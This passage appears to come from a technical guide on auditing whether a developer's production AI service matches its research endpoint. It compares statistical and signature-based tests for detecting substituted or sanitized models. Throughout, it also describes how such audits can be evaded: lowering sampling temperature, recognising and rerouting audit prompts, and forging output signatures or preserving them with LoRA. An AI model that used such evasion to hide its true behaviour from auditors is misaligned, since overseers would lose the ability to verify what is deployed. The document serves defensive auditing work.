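Here *S* is the average score of a batch. With 1,000 honest batches and α = 1%, τ is the eleventh-highest score, so ten batches score above it. The auditor should check this threshold on calibration data not used to choose it. Karvonen and colleagues set aside half of their tokens for this check. They built their batches from randomly chosen tokens, but an auditor would do better to keep whole replies together and include data from several days. Tokens from the same reply or the same busy afternoon tend to deviate together.

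Pooling can be unfair to an honest developer with unusual hardware. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% across a pool of five equally represented configurations, and every batch above the threshold comes from the same configuration. A developer who uses only that configuration fails 5% of the time. Calibrating each configuration separately, as Lu and colleagues do in CertClaim, avoids this problem.

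A wide pool can also hide a substitution. Karvonen and colleagues showed how quickly this happens with Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Honest setups in the pool | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 8-bit cache | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the matching H200 setup | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Several GPU setups, all running vLLM | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The same setups plus Hugging Face | Missed | Hard to detect | Detected |

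In the pool of vLLM setups, more data did not help the average score detect the temperature change. Even with 10,000 tokens, it did no better than chance at a 1% false positive rate, because the differences between honest GPUs were systematic and did not average out. The average also missed another small fault, a simulated bug in which the service occasionally picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. A score that counted only the rarest and largest gaps detected this bug reliably with 10,000 tokens. A narrowly sanitized model might similarly show a few large differences among thousands of ordinary tokens, so an auditor should plan to use both scores. The chosen false positive rate must then apply to the two together.

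The simplest way to keep the pool narrow is to run the research endpoint on the same type of chip and the same software as production. If production uses several configurations, the developer can offer a matching research setup for each. If only 1% of customers use a noisy configuration, the developer can leave that traffic out of the claim.

### When only the developer can run the model

Karvonen and colleagues assume that the verifier can run the claimed model on trusted hardware. Here the developer makes the calibration runs, so it can inflate the honest mismatch rate it reports until a substituted model passes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved the equivalent result for fairness audits. The auditor therefore needs a limit on that rate from a source other than the developer.

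Watching a service over time can provide part of this measurement. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints for more than four months without any calibration runs from the providers. They compared each endpoint with its own recent past and reported a change only if the shift was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes. An auditor can use this method to check whether the production model changed during an audit, but it cannot detect a difference between the research and production endpoints that was present from the start.

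The auditor can run an open-weight model of similar design on the same types of chips and software, and measure how much its outputs vary. If the developer's calibration runs vary ten times as much, the developer should have to explain why before those runs enter the pool. The comparison is rough, as the contrast between Llama and Qwen3-30B-A3B shows, so it supports a generous cap on variation rather than a precise threshold. But the developer cannot raise the cap by adding noise to its own runs.

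Karvonen and colleagues suggest a shortcut that avoids collecting every honest configuration and also works with a stand-in model. The verifier makes a small change to one setup, such as switching to an 8-bit cache, and tolerates any difference no larger than the one this change produces. This rule is easy to explain and to write into an access agreement. It works less well against a sanitized model, because an alteration that affects only a few topics could shift the average less than an 8-bit cache does but matter far more to an audit. The auditor should therefore apply the tolerance separately to each group of prompts, so that agreement on cooking and arithmetic cannot offset a large gap on prompts about deception.

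### Investigating a mismatch

A result above the threshold gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but the cause may be mundane. In two well-documented cases from 2025, behaviour differed greatly even though no sanitized model was involved.

Between August and early September, three bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third, a fault in the compiler for Google's chips, could make the service drop the most probable token. This compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

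The other case concerns Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that other vendors also sell access to. Moonshot tested how closely these vendors' services matched its own when the model made tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program. Some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity. Nobody has established what caused those gaps, but vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a similar failure. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls from Moonshot's test, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

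An auditor who sees a mismatch should first save the prompts, replies and times, then repeat the queries at different hours and from several accounts. The Anthropic routing error shows why one account is not enough. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so 100 independent queries would have had a 55% chance of hitting it at least once. But a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably be sent there again, so queries from one account might have hit the fault constantly while those from another never did. If a mismatch comes and goes, a fault in the service becomes more likely, though a developer who switches models only for suspected auditors could produce the same pattern.

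If the mismatch persists, the auditor changes one setting at a time, starting with the prompt because it is easy to check and often the cause. The vLLM engineer built the full prompt by hand and sent it to a lower-level interface that skipped vLLM's own formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the formatting had caused them. It had been leaving out the marker that signals the model to begin its reply. vLLM also had two smaller faults: it garbled empty messages in the conversation history, and it discarded valid tool calls with slightly unusual labels. An auditor can look for similar faults by comparing the exact token IDs that each endpoint feeds to the model, if the developer agrees to return them. The auditor then moves on to the sampling settings, the number format and finally the hardware.

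The auditor should also ask for the developer's change log and compare its dates with the start of the mismatch. In Anthropic's case, the share of misrouted requests rose to 16% in the worst hour, after a change to load balancing between servers that the company considered routine. Anthropic did not immediately connect that change with the complaints, so the log has to cover routine operations as well as model updates. Developers may not share the log voluntarily. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not answer and the other two said they could not share details.

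A developer's explanation for a mismatch should predict when the mismatch appears, as well as fit the differences already observed. If the developer blames a missing marker in the prompt, it can remove that marker at the research endpoint. The same prompts should then produce differences of the same size, and restoring the marker should make those differences disappear. The auditor can repeat the check with prompts the developer has not seen. Anthropic's account of its bugs is detailed and plausible, but it comes from Anthropic, so an auditor in a similar dispute should ask for this kind of demonstration.

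If the specification allows the difference confirmed as the cause, the auditor adds that configuration to the calibration and reruns the test on new prompts. If the specification does not allow it, the developer's claim was false for the affected dates, even if the difference was accidental. The auditor may then have to repeat the work behind any findings from that period.

Sometimes an explanation covers only part of the gap. After the repairs to Kimi K2's prompts, the number of valid tool calls on vLLM rose to roughly 1,000, but more than 300 other calls still failed. Some of these were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with an extra component called the "Enforcer", which restricts which tokens the model can generate. The engineer would have missed this difference between the two services by stopping at the first convincing cause.

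## Testing against a production service that returns only text

When a production service returns only text, the auditor can't compare its logits with the research endpoint's, but can run the production replies through the research endpoint to measure how likely they are. If both endpoints run the same model with the same settings, the research endpoint should assign the production replies about the same likelihood as its own.

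The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the production API from customer accounts and saves the replies.
2. The research endpoint answers the same prompts, using the production system prompt and sampling settings.
3. The auditor replays both sets of replies at the research endpoint.
4. A statistical test compares the two sets of scores.

The auditor should finish sending the prompts to the production service before sending any to the research endpoint. Otherwise, the developer could learn the prompts from the research endpoint and watch for them in production.

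Most published tests assume a trusted copy of the model. Here the research endpoint takes that copy's place, so a passed test shows only that the developer's two services agree. Even that conclusion requires the endpoint to treat replayed production replies like any other input, because it receives the reply before it returns any logits. A developer who keeps logs could recognise a production reply and send it to the model that wrote it, while running a sanitized model for the rest of the auditor's research. A failed test is easier to interpret, since a developer who runs the same model on both services has no reason to make them disagree.

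### Comparing replies with replies

One group of tests does not use logits at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from both services and count the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the services run different models, two replies from the same service will tend to match more often than two replies from different services. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures this gap:

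MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *r*)]

Here *k* is the number of matching positions, *p* and *p*′ are production replies to one prompt, *r* and *r*′ are research replies to it, and E is an average. If pairs from the same service match in 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match in 10, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the services differ.

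Gao and colleagues tried this test on five open-weight models, using 25 prompts with about ten replies to each and 50 tokens per reply. The test's median power was 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected retraining more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining on one subject therefore left traces in another, which is encouraging for an auditor who suspects a sanitized model. But nobody in that experiment was trying to hide the change, and a developer could train a sanitized model to imitate the original on ordinary prompts.

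The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed. Replies from one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies did.

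Later experiments were less favourable. Cai and colleagues found that the test's power stayed below 20% when they replaced a smaller model with its 8-bit version. The test worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5%, the false positive rate, when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version. The test is also sensitive to trivial formatting. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a commercial audit in which the test flagged a Mistral service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

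Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style also struggle to detect small changes. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 replies per model version and tested whether they could distinguish original models from 8-bit versions. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about chance, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model to identify itself was also unreliable, because a hidden instruction could make it give another company's name.

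*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the auditor's situation because its method needs only a reference API, not a copy of the model. It asks for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that the reference model answers consistently, even if wrongly. A consistent mistake is useful because another model is unlikely to make the same one. On new queries, four reference models repeated their recorded answers 84–93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44–79% of the time. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price range or cheaper, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution.

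Those substitutes were mostly different models with different knowledge. A sanitized model retrained from the deployed one would probably reproduce the same obscure facts and mistakes, so this method is better suited to detecting a cheaper replacement than a sanitized copy.

### Ranking each reply among research replies

Zhu and colleagues use the logits to measure how typical each production reply is. At each position, they rank every token in the vocabulary from most to least likely and note the rank of the token that appears in the reply. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. If the tokens in a four-token reply ranked 1, 1, 3 and 1, its score would be (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.27.

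For each prompt, the auditor collects one production reply and 100 research replies, scores them all, and records the share of research replies that score lower than the production reply, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If production uses another model, the shares tend to bunch together, often near 1 because the reply contains tokens the research model considers unlikely. With *n* prompts and the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching:

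ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest share. Evenly spread shares give an ω² close to zero, and the auditor rejects the claim if ω² exceeds the 95th percentile of the values expected under a true claim.

Zhu and colleagues varied the proportion of substituted requests from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. Each audit used 100 production replies. The rank-based test used one reply to each of 100 prompts, and Model Equality Testing used ten replies to each of 10 prompts. A test that could not detect substitution would average about 5%.

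| Change to the production service | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt that removes safeguards (two models, three prompts) | 86–90% | 75–82% |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% |
| 4-bit Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 21% |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 16% |
| 8-bit Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 4% |

The rank-based test was best at detecting hidden instructions and also detected light retraining, which matters more to a safety auditor than 8-bit rounding does. It needs only one production reply per prompt, so the queries can look like normal traffic. But the research endpoint must generate 10,000 replies to audit 100 prompts. The researchers did not test it against a developer who knew the method and could redirect prompts likely to produce unusual ranks.

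### Measuring average surprise

An auditor can avoid generating all those research replies by measuring how improbable the production tokens are. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Averaged over all tokens, this is the cross-entropy:

average surprise = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

In the earlier example, "Paris", "the" and "Lyon" had probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so their surprises are 0.14, 2.14 and 4.14 nats. A service that sampled from those probabilities would average 0.44 nats, while one that chose the three tokens 80%, 15% and 5% of the time would average 0.64. The auditor can calculate the expected 0.44 from the logits if they know the production temperature and any cut-offs for unlikely tokens.

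A dishonest developer can defeat this test by lowering the temperature. Compressing a model tends to make its output slightly less probable under the original model, and lowering the temperature makes it more probable. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.89 so that its average surprisal (negative log probability) matched the original's, and detection based on the average fell to near chance. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85 nats, so an auditor who checks the spread as well as the average may notice the trick.

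### How much text the auditor needs

The size of the audit depends on the expected shift in average surprise, δ, and the standard deviation of surprise from token to token, σ. If the tokens are independent, the number required is

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) σ / δ)²

For a 5% false positive rate and 90% power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 1.282. Suppose a substitution raises the average by 0.05 nats and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then *n* is (2.927 × 1.5 / 0.05)², or about 7,700 tokens (39 replies of 200 tokens each). If the auditor estimates the expected surprise from an equally large sample of research replies instead of calculating it from the logits, each sample needs to be twice that size.

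The assumed standard deviation is somewhat conservative. Karvonen and colleagues measured values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for three open-weight models, and 4-bit weights raised the average by 0.02 to 0.06 nats. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Their setup excluded very unlikely tokens, which reduces the spread, so an auditor would need more tokens to test a service without such cut-offs.

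The auditor needs much more text if the developer sends only some requests to the other model. If a tenth of requests go to it, the average shift falls from 0.05 to 0.005 nats. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, the auditor needs a hundred times as much text, about 770,000 tokens. If one request in a hundred goes to the other model, they need 77 million. The same arithmetic applies to a sanitized model that differs from the deployed one on only a tenth of the auditor's prompts.

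Collecting more text may not help at that point. Karvonen and colleagues found an average surprise of 0.50 or 0.51 nats across honest setups of Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the hardware and software. A constant offset of 0.01 nats between two honest services would be twice the shift the auditor is looking for.

Tokens within a reply are also not independent. Every token in a poem may be hard to predict, while every token in a list of consecutive numbers is easy, so 200 tokens from one reply give less information than 200 tokens from separate replies. If a reply has *m* tokens and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the auditor must multiply the sample size by

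1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

A correlation of only 0.02 in 200-token replies makes this factor about 5. The audit then needs about 38,000 tokens, or 192 replies instead of 39.

Subtracting the expected surprise at each position removes much of this problem, because a poem's tokens are then compared with the model's predictions for a poem. But a hidden instruction or a substitute model can still shift a whole reply at once. An auditor should therefore prefer many short replies to a few long ones, and treat each reply as one observation when calculating the false positive rate. Fang and colleagues similarly send up to ten questions in one request and treat the request as one observation when they test for partial substitution.

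### Counting unusual replies

Averages are a poor way to find a few substituted replies among many genuine ones. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) show that if a share ε of requests goes to a substitute model, the number of queries needed to detect it grows with 1/ε² when its replies differ only slightly from genuine ones, but with 1/ε when they contain features that rarely appear in genuine replies.

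Suppose a service sends some requests to a substitute model, and half of the substitute's replies contain something the claimed model would never write. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, an auditor who collects 45 replies has a 90% chance of seeing at least one of these replies. If only a hundredth do, the auditor needs about 460 replies for the same chance, so the number needed grows in proportion to how rare the substitution is.

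Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for such replies with the logits. For each reply they calculate

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the expected variance. A *z* above 3 means that the reply is much more surprising than the claimed model's own replies usually are. The auditor counts these replies and compares the total with a threshold.

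An honest service can also produce unusual replies if it uses a different temperature, a default system prompt or a penalty for repeating words. API-TAIL first chooses the temperature that brings the total of the batch's *z*-scores closest to zero, which corrects for most changes that affect every reply. It then sets the threshold by running the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the one with the highest count. Leaving out the repetition penalties caused the Qwen developer's own service to fail 27% of audits on short replies.

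With 200 requests per audit, Mei and colleagues wrongly flagged each of 26 honest commercial services at most 7% of the time. When they replaced a tenth of the replies with replies from another model, they detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length. Under the same broad set of configurations, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test detected none of the substitutions they tried. Mei and colleagues adapted those two tests themselves, so the comparison may favour their own method, but the result fits the pattern in CertClaim, where a longer list of authorised deployments made substitution harder to detect.

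API-TAIL, too, sometimes missed the closest substitutes. It had only 33% power on short replies from the previous release of Qwen. On long replies from that release on the developer's own platform, its power never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests were substituted. Services running 4-bit weights also passed the test on short replies. A sanitized model could be at least as close to the deployed one as these substitutes were.

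The test's power on long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8% when Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the research endpoint should return logits for the whole vocabulary. Fitting the temperature helps mainly when the auditor doesn't know it. If the deployment specification states the production temperature, the auditor should also run the test at that value, because a fitted temperature could hide part of a real difference between the models.

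### Sharing the random seed

All the tests so far allow for random sampling. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues used to measure honest variation, removes most of this randomness. Many services add random noise to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so an auditor who knows the seed and the sampling code can reproduce the noise and predict almost every token.

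Take the logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "Paris", "the" and "Lyon" again, at temperature 1. If the seed produces noise of 0.2, 2.9 and −0.4, the totals are 5.2, 5.9 and 0.6, and the service should choose "the". If it returns "Paris" instead, the Token-DiFR score is 5.9 − 5.2 = 0.7. In general,

score = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*꜀ + *T g*꜀)

where *ℓ* is a logit, *g* is the noise, *T* is the temperature, *v* is the token the auditor predicts and *c* is the token the service returned. Rounding differences usually cause small positive scores, because they change the choice only when two totals are close.

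Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 300 tokens with an AUC of 0.9993, or 0.977 when Karvonen and colleagues counted only false positive rates below 1%. Detecting an 8-bit cache equally well took up to 10,000 tokens. Average surprise needed roughly five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization. The temperature trick also failed against Token-DiFR, because a substitute has to reproduce particular token choices, not just match an average. However, average surprise detected the small temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the mean Token-DiFR score missed.

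For a closed model, the research endpoint must supply the logits, and the production service must accept a seed and use sampling code that the auditor can reproduce. Some services speed up generation by using a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The developer would have to record how such a service chose each token.

If the service does not accept seeds, the auditor can request greedy decoding (temperature zero) and check whether each production token has the highest logit in the replay. However, a developer could pass this check by serving the claimed model only at temperature zero. Seeded requests carry the same risk if few ordinary customers use seeds.

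### Choosing among the tests

An auditor with full logits should start with average surprise and API-TAIL, because both can use the same replies and replays. Average surprise is sensitive to small changes that affect every reply, while API-TAIL can find a few very unusual replies. If the production service supports seeds, Token-DiFR is the best test to add for detecting small changes. The agreed false positive rate must cover all the chosen tests together.

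| Test | From the production API | From the research endpoint | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 10 replies to each of 25 prompts | Text | Large changes, when logits are unavailable | Repeated prompts are conspicuous; partial substitution is hard to detect |
| Knowledge questions (KBF) | Short factual answers | Text | A different or cheaper model | Probably misses a retrained copy of the same model |
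| Rank-based uniformity test | One reply to each of 100 prompts | Logits and 100 replies per prompt | Hidden instructions and retraining | Needs many research replies; often misses 8-bit weights |
| Average surprise | Thousands of tokens | Logits | Small changes that affect every reply | A lower temperature can hide a substitution |
| API-TAIL | One reply to each of 200 prompts | Logits for the whole vocabulary | Substitution of some requests | Close relatives of the claimed model can pass |
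| Token-DiFR | 300 to 10,000 tokens with a known seed | Logits, plus the production sampling code | Quantization and other small changes | The developer may treat requests with a seed differently |

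## Testing against a production service that returns log probabilities

Some production services return log probabilities with the text, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. An auditor can compare these values directly with those from the research endpoint, which takes far less text than a test that uses only sampled tokens.

### Direct comparison

The auditor sends a prompt to the production API and saves the reply with its log probabilities. They then replay the prompt and reply at the research endpoint, with the same hidden instructions, and convert the logits into log probabilities. Both models have now processed the same prefix at every position, so the auditor can subtract one set of values from the other:

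*D* = (1/*n*) Σ |log *p*(production) − log *p*(research)|

The sum covers every token that the production API listed at every position, and *n* is the number of values. In the earlier example, the research endpoint gave "Paris", "the" and "Lyon" log probabilities of −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. If the production API returns −0.16, −2.05 and −4.00, the absolute differences are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.14, and *D* is 0.08. The auditor compares *D* with the threshold from the calibration runs. If honest deployments seldom exceed 0.02, the two services differ, although both would answer "Paris" most of the time. The formula uses absolute values because a model that gives some tokens too much probability must give others too little, so signed differences would partly cancel.

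Testing log probabilities takes less text than testing sampled output because log probabilities contain no sampling noise. If rounding noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats and a substitution shifts the values by 0.05 nats, two values would be enough by the sample-size formula for average surprise. The text test needed about 7,700 tokens for a shift of the same size. In practice, constant offsets between chips or software limit what the test can detect. Cai and colleagues ran the same model under different versions of vLLM and Hugging Face, on A100 and H100 chips, and the log probabilities differed within the first 20 tokens. They still rate log probabilities as the strongest software test, but conclude that it cannot work on a closed model because the auditor has no reference copy. A research endpoint supplies that reference, but it comes from the developer under audit.

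The production log probabilities also come from the developer, and another model may have computed them after the reply was finished. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider who recognises an audit query could generate log probabilities on demand from the claimed model. The auditor should therefore check the log probabilities against the text returned with them. At temperature 1, tokens with a reported probability of 10% should appear about one time in ten. With greedy decoding, every token should have the highest reported probability at its position. The temperature 1 check is a form of the average-surprise test and needs just as much text, so log probabilities reduce the text needed only if the auditor trusts them without this check.

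Agreement can also be suspiciously close. If the specification lists different chips for the two endpoints, log probabilities that match to the last digit suggest that one service is passing on numbers computed by the other.

### Monitoring a single token

The method that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor commercial services, log probability tracking, needs only one token of output. The auditor sends the letter "x" to two services, or to one service at two different times, and repeats the request perhaps ten times on each side. Every response contains a short list of likely first tokens with their log probabilities. The auditor averages each token's values on each side and calculates

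*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and *m* is the number of different tokens that appeared in any list. If a token is missing from one list, the auditor gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher. Shuffling the responses between the two groups, as in Model Equality Testing, shows how large *S* would be by chance.

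Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They made the versions by retraining each model, deleting weights or adding random noise, in steps from barely perceptible to severe. They compared the method with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | Average AUC | Tokens per test (input + output) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
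|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 + 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 + 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 29,000 + 20,000 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. Log probability tracking detected a single step of retraining on one example. It also reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing could do so only when half were deleted. A longer prompt helped very little, probably because retraining and compression change nearly all the weights and so affect even the reply to the prompt "x".

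All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that uses little compute and adds a small correction to some of the weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary retraining. A developer making a sanitized model with LoRA would probably have to train it harder than that to change its behaviour, which would also make the retraining easier to detect.

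Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic change as a finding, including a new type of chip. This sensitivity is partly a drawback in an audit of two endpoints. If the research and production services run on different hardware, the auditor should keep the statistic *S* but set its threshold from the calibration runs instead of from shuffling.

The fixed prompt is also easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could store the old response to it, or refuse very short requests. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through the reseller OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Hourly requests with 16 output tokens would still cost less than $2 a year at the same prices.

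### The linear signature

Comparing outputs directly requires sending the same prompt to both endpoints. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes a test that works without the prompt, because it checks whether an output could have come from a particular output layer.

The unembedding matrix *W* has one column for each entry of the final hidden state *h*. If *w*₁ to *w*_d are its columns, then

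*z* = *W h* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*_d *w*_d

Every set of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same *d* columns. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state with 4,096 entries, its logits form a list of 100,000 numbers that can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, called a subspace. Two models with different output layers have different subspaces, and logits from one will almost never lie in the other's subspace.

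Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two entries, and the columns of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The output (2, 1, −2, −1) is consistent with this model because it equals twice the first column plus the second. For the output (2, 1, −1, −2), the closest combination is 1.5 times each column, or (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5). This leaves a residual of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose length is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Because the residual is not zero, this output did not come from the toy model.

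Production services return log probabilities instead of logits, but centring makes the two comparable. Each log probability equals the logit minus the same constant for every token. Centring subtracts the average of the full list from each entry, which removes the constant. For the logits (2, 1, −2, −1), the log probabilities are about −0.36, −1.36, −4.36 and −3.36, and their average is −2.36. Subtracting that average recovers the original logits exactly because they already averaged zero. A real model's logits are recovered only up to a constant, so the auditor centres the research endpoint's logits in the same way before comparing.

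To learn the subspace, the auditor collects slightly more than *d* independent outputs from the research endpoint. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, 25 replies of 200 tokens would probably be enough, since a replay returns logits at every position. The auditor then finds the linear combination of these outputs closest to a production output and measures the residual, which should be close to zero, apart from rounding.

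Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published many checkpoints from its training. An output from the step-120,000 checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace, but not the subspaces of the checkpoints just before and after it or of similar models. So the test could detect the changes that ordinary training made to the output layer between neighbouring checkpoints.

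The number of independent directions also gives the width of the hidden state. Finlayson and colleagues used nearly 6,000 outputs of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to put an upper limit of 4,600 to 4,650 on its width, and guessed that the true figure was 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two. A developer who served a narrower, cheaper model in production would fail this check.

### The ellipse signature

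The linear signature is easy to copy, because anyone who collects enough outputs can work out the subspace and invent new outputs that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) adds a constraint that is much harder for outsiders to imitate.

Nearly all current language models have a normalization layer just before the output layer, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. If that length is 1, the layer turns a vector *x* into

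*u* = *x* / √(*x*₁² + … + *x*_d²)

and *u* always lies on the surface of a sphere. The model then usually multiplies each entry by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift β to produce the final hidden state. The logits are

*z* = *W*(γ ⊙ *u* + β)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. These steps stretch, rotate and move the sphere, which turns it into a high-dimensional ellipse. Every genuine output lies on that ellipse inside the model's subspace.

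Suppose the toy model has a normalization layer with no stretch or shift, so every hidden state it produces has length 1. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so its logits, (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8), pass the ellipse test. The logits (0.6, 0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and the earlier output (2, 1, −2, −1) both fit the subspace but fail the ellipse test, because their hidden states have lengths 0.85 and 2.24. In a real test, the auditor centres the log probabilities, reverses the output layer and checks whether the resulting vector has length 1. Real normalization layers include a small constant that leaves outputs just inside the ellipse, but the effect is tiny in large models.

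Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. To make the test harder, they first forged the linear signature by adjusting each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces. Each model's outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

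### The cost of forgery and who bears it

The only known way for an outsider to forge the signature is to reconstruct the ellipse from the model's outputs. The number of outputs required is roughly half the square of the hidden state's width. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting them at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Width of hidden state | Outputs needed | Cost |
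|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The outsider must then fit an ellipse to these outputs, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues reconstructed the ellipse of a model of width 64. Extrapolating from small examples, they estimate that doing this for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn against taking the figure literally. Nobody has proved that forgery must be this hard, so somebody may find a faster method.

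They propose using the ellipse like the secret key in a message authentication code, a tag that lets anyone with the key check where a message came from. Developers would give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a customer complained about a harmful reply and the developer denied producing it, the third party could check whether the customer's saved log probabilities lay on the ellipse.

A dishonest customer could still assemble genuine outputs from different conversations into a reply that the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the third party could either search a database of everything the model had produced, or use a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from each set of log probabilities and look for pieces that do not belong together.

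This protocol guards against customers and resellers, who find forgery hard because they lack the model's parameters. The developer has the parameters, so it can take any vector of length 1, apply its own output layer and get a perfectly signed output. If it attaches the production model's normalization and output layers to a sanitized model, every output from the research endpoint will pass. Forgery is not hard for the auditor either if the endpoint returns final hidden states, because the auditor can use them to fit the output layer directly.

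A failed test also needs supporting records. Anyone can make up numbers that don't lie on an ellipse, so the developer could deny that its API returned them. The auditor should keep signed responses or have a witness present when collecting them.

### What both signatures miss

Both signatures identify the last part of the network and provide little information about the earlier layers. If a developer retrains those earlier layers but freezes the output layer and the normalization parameters, the sanitized model will share both signatures with the deployed one. This takes no special effort. For example, the LoRA variants that Chauvin and colleagues made changed only the attention layers, so their output layers were identical to the original's.

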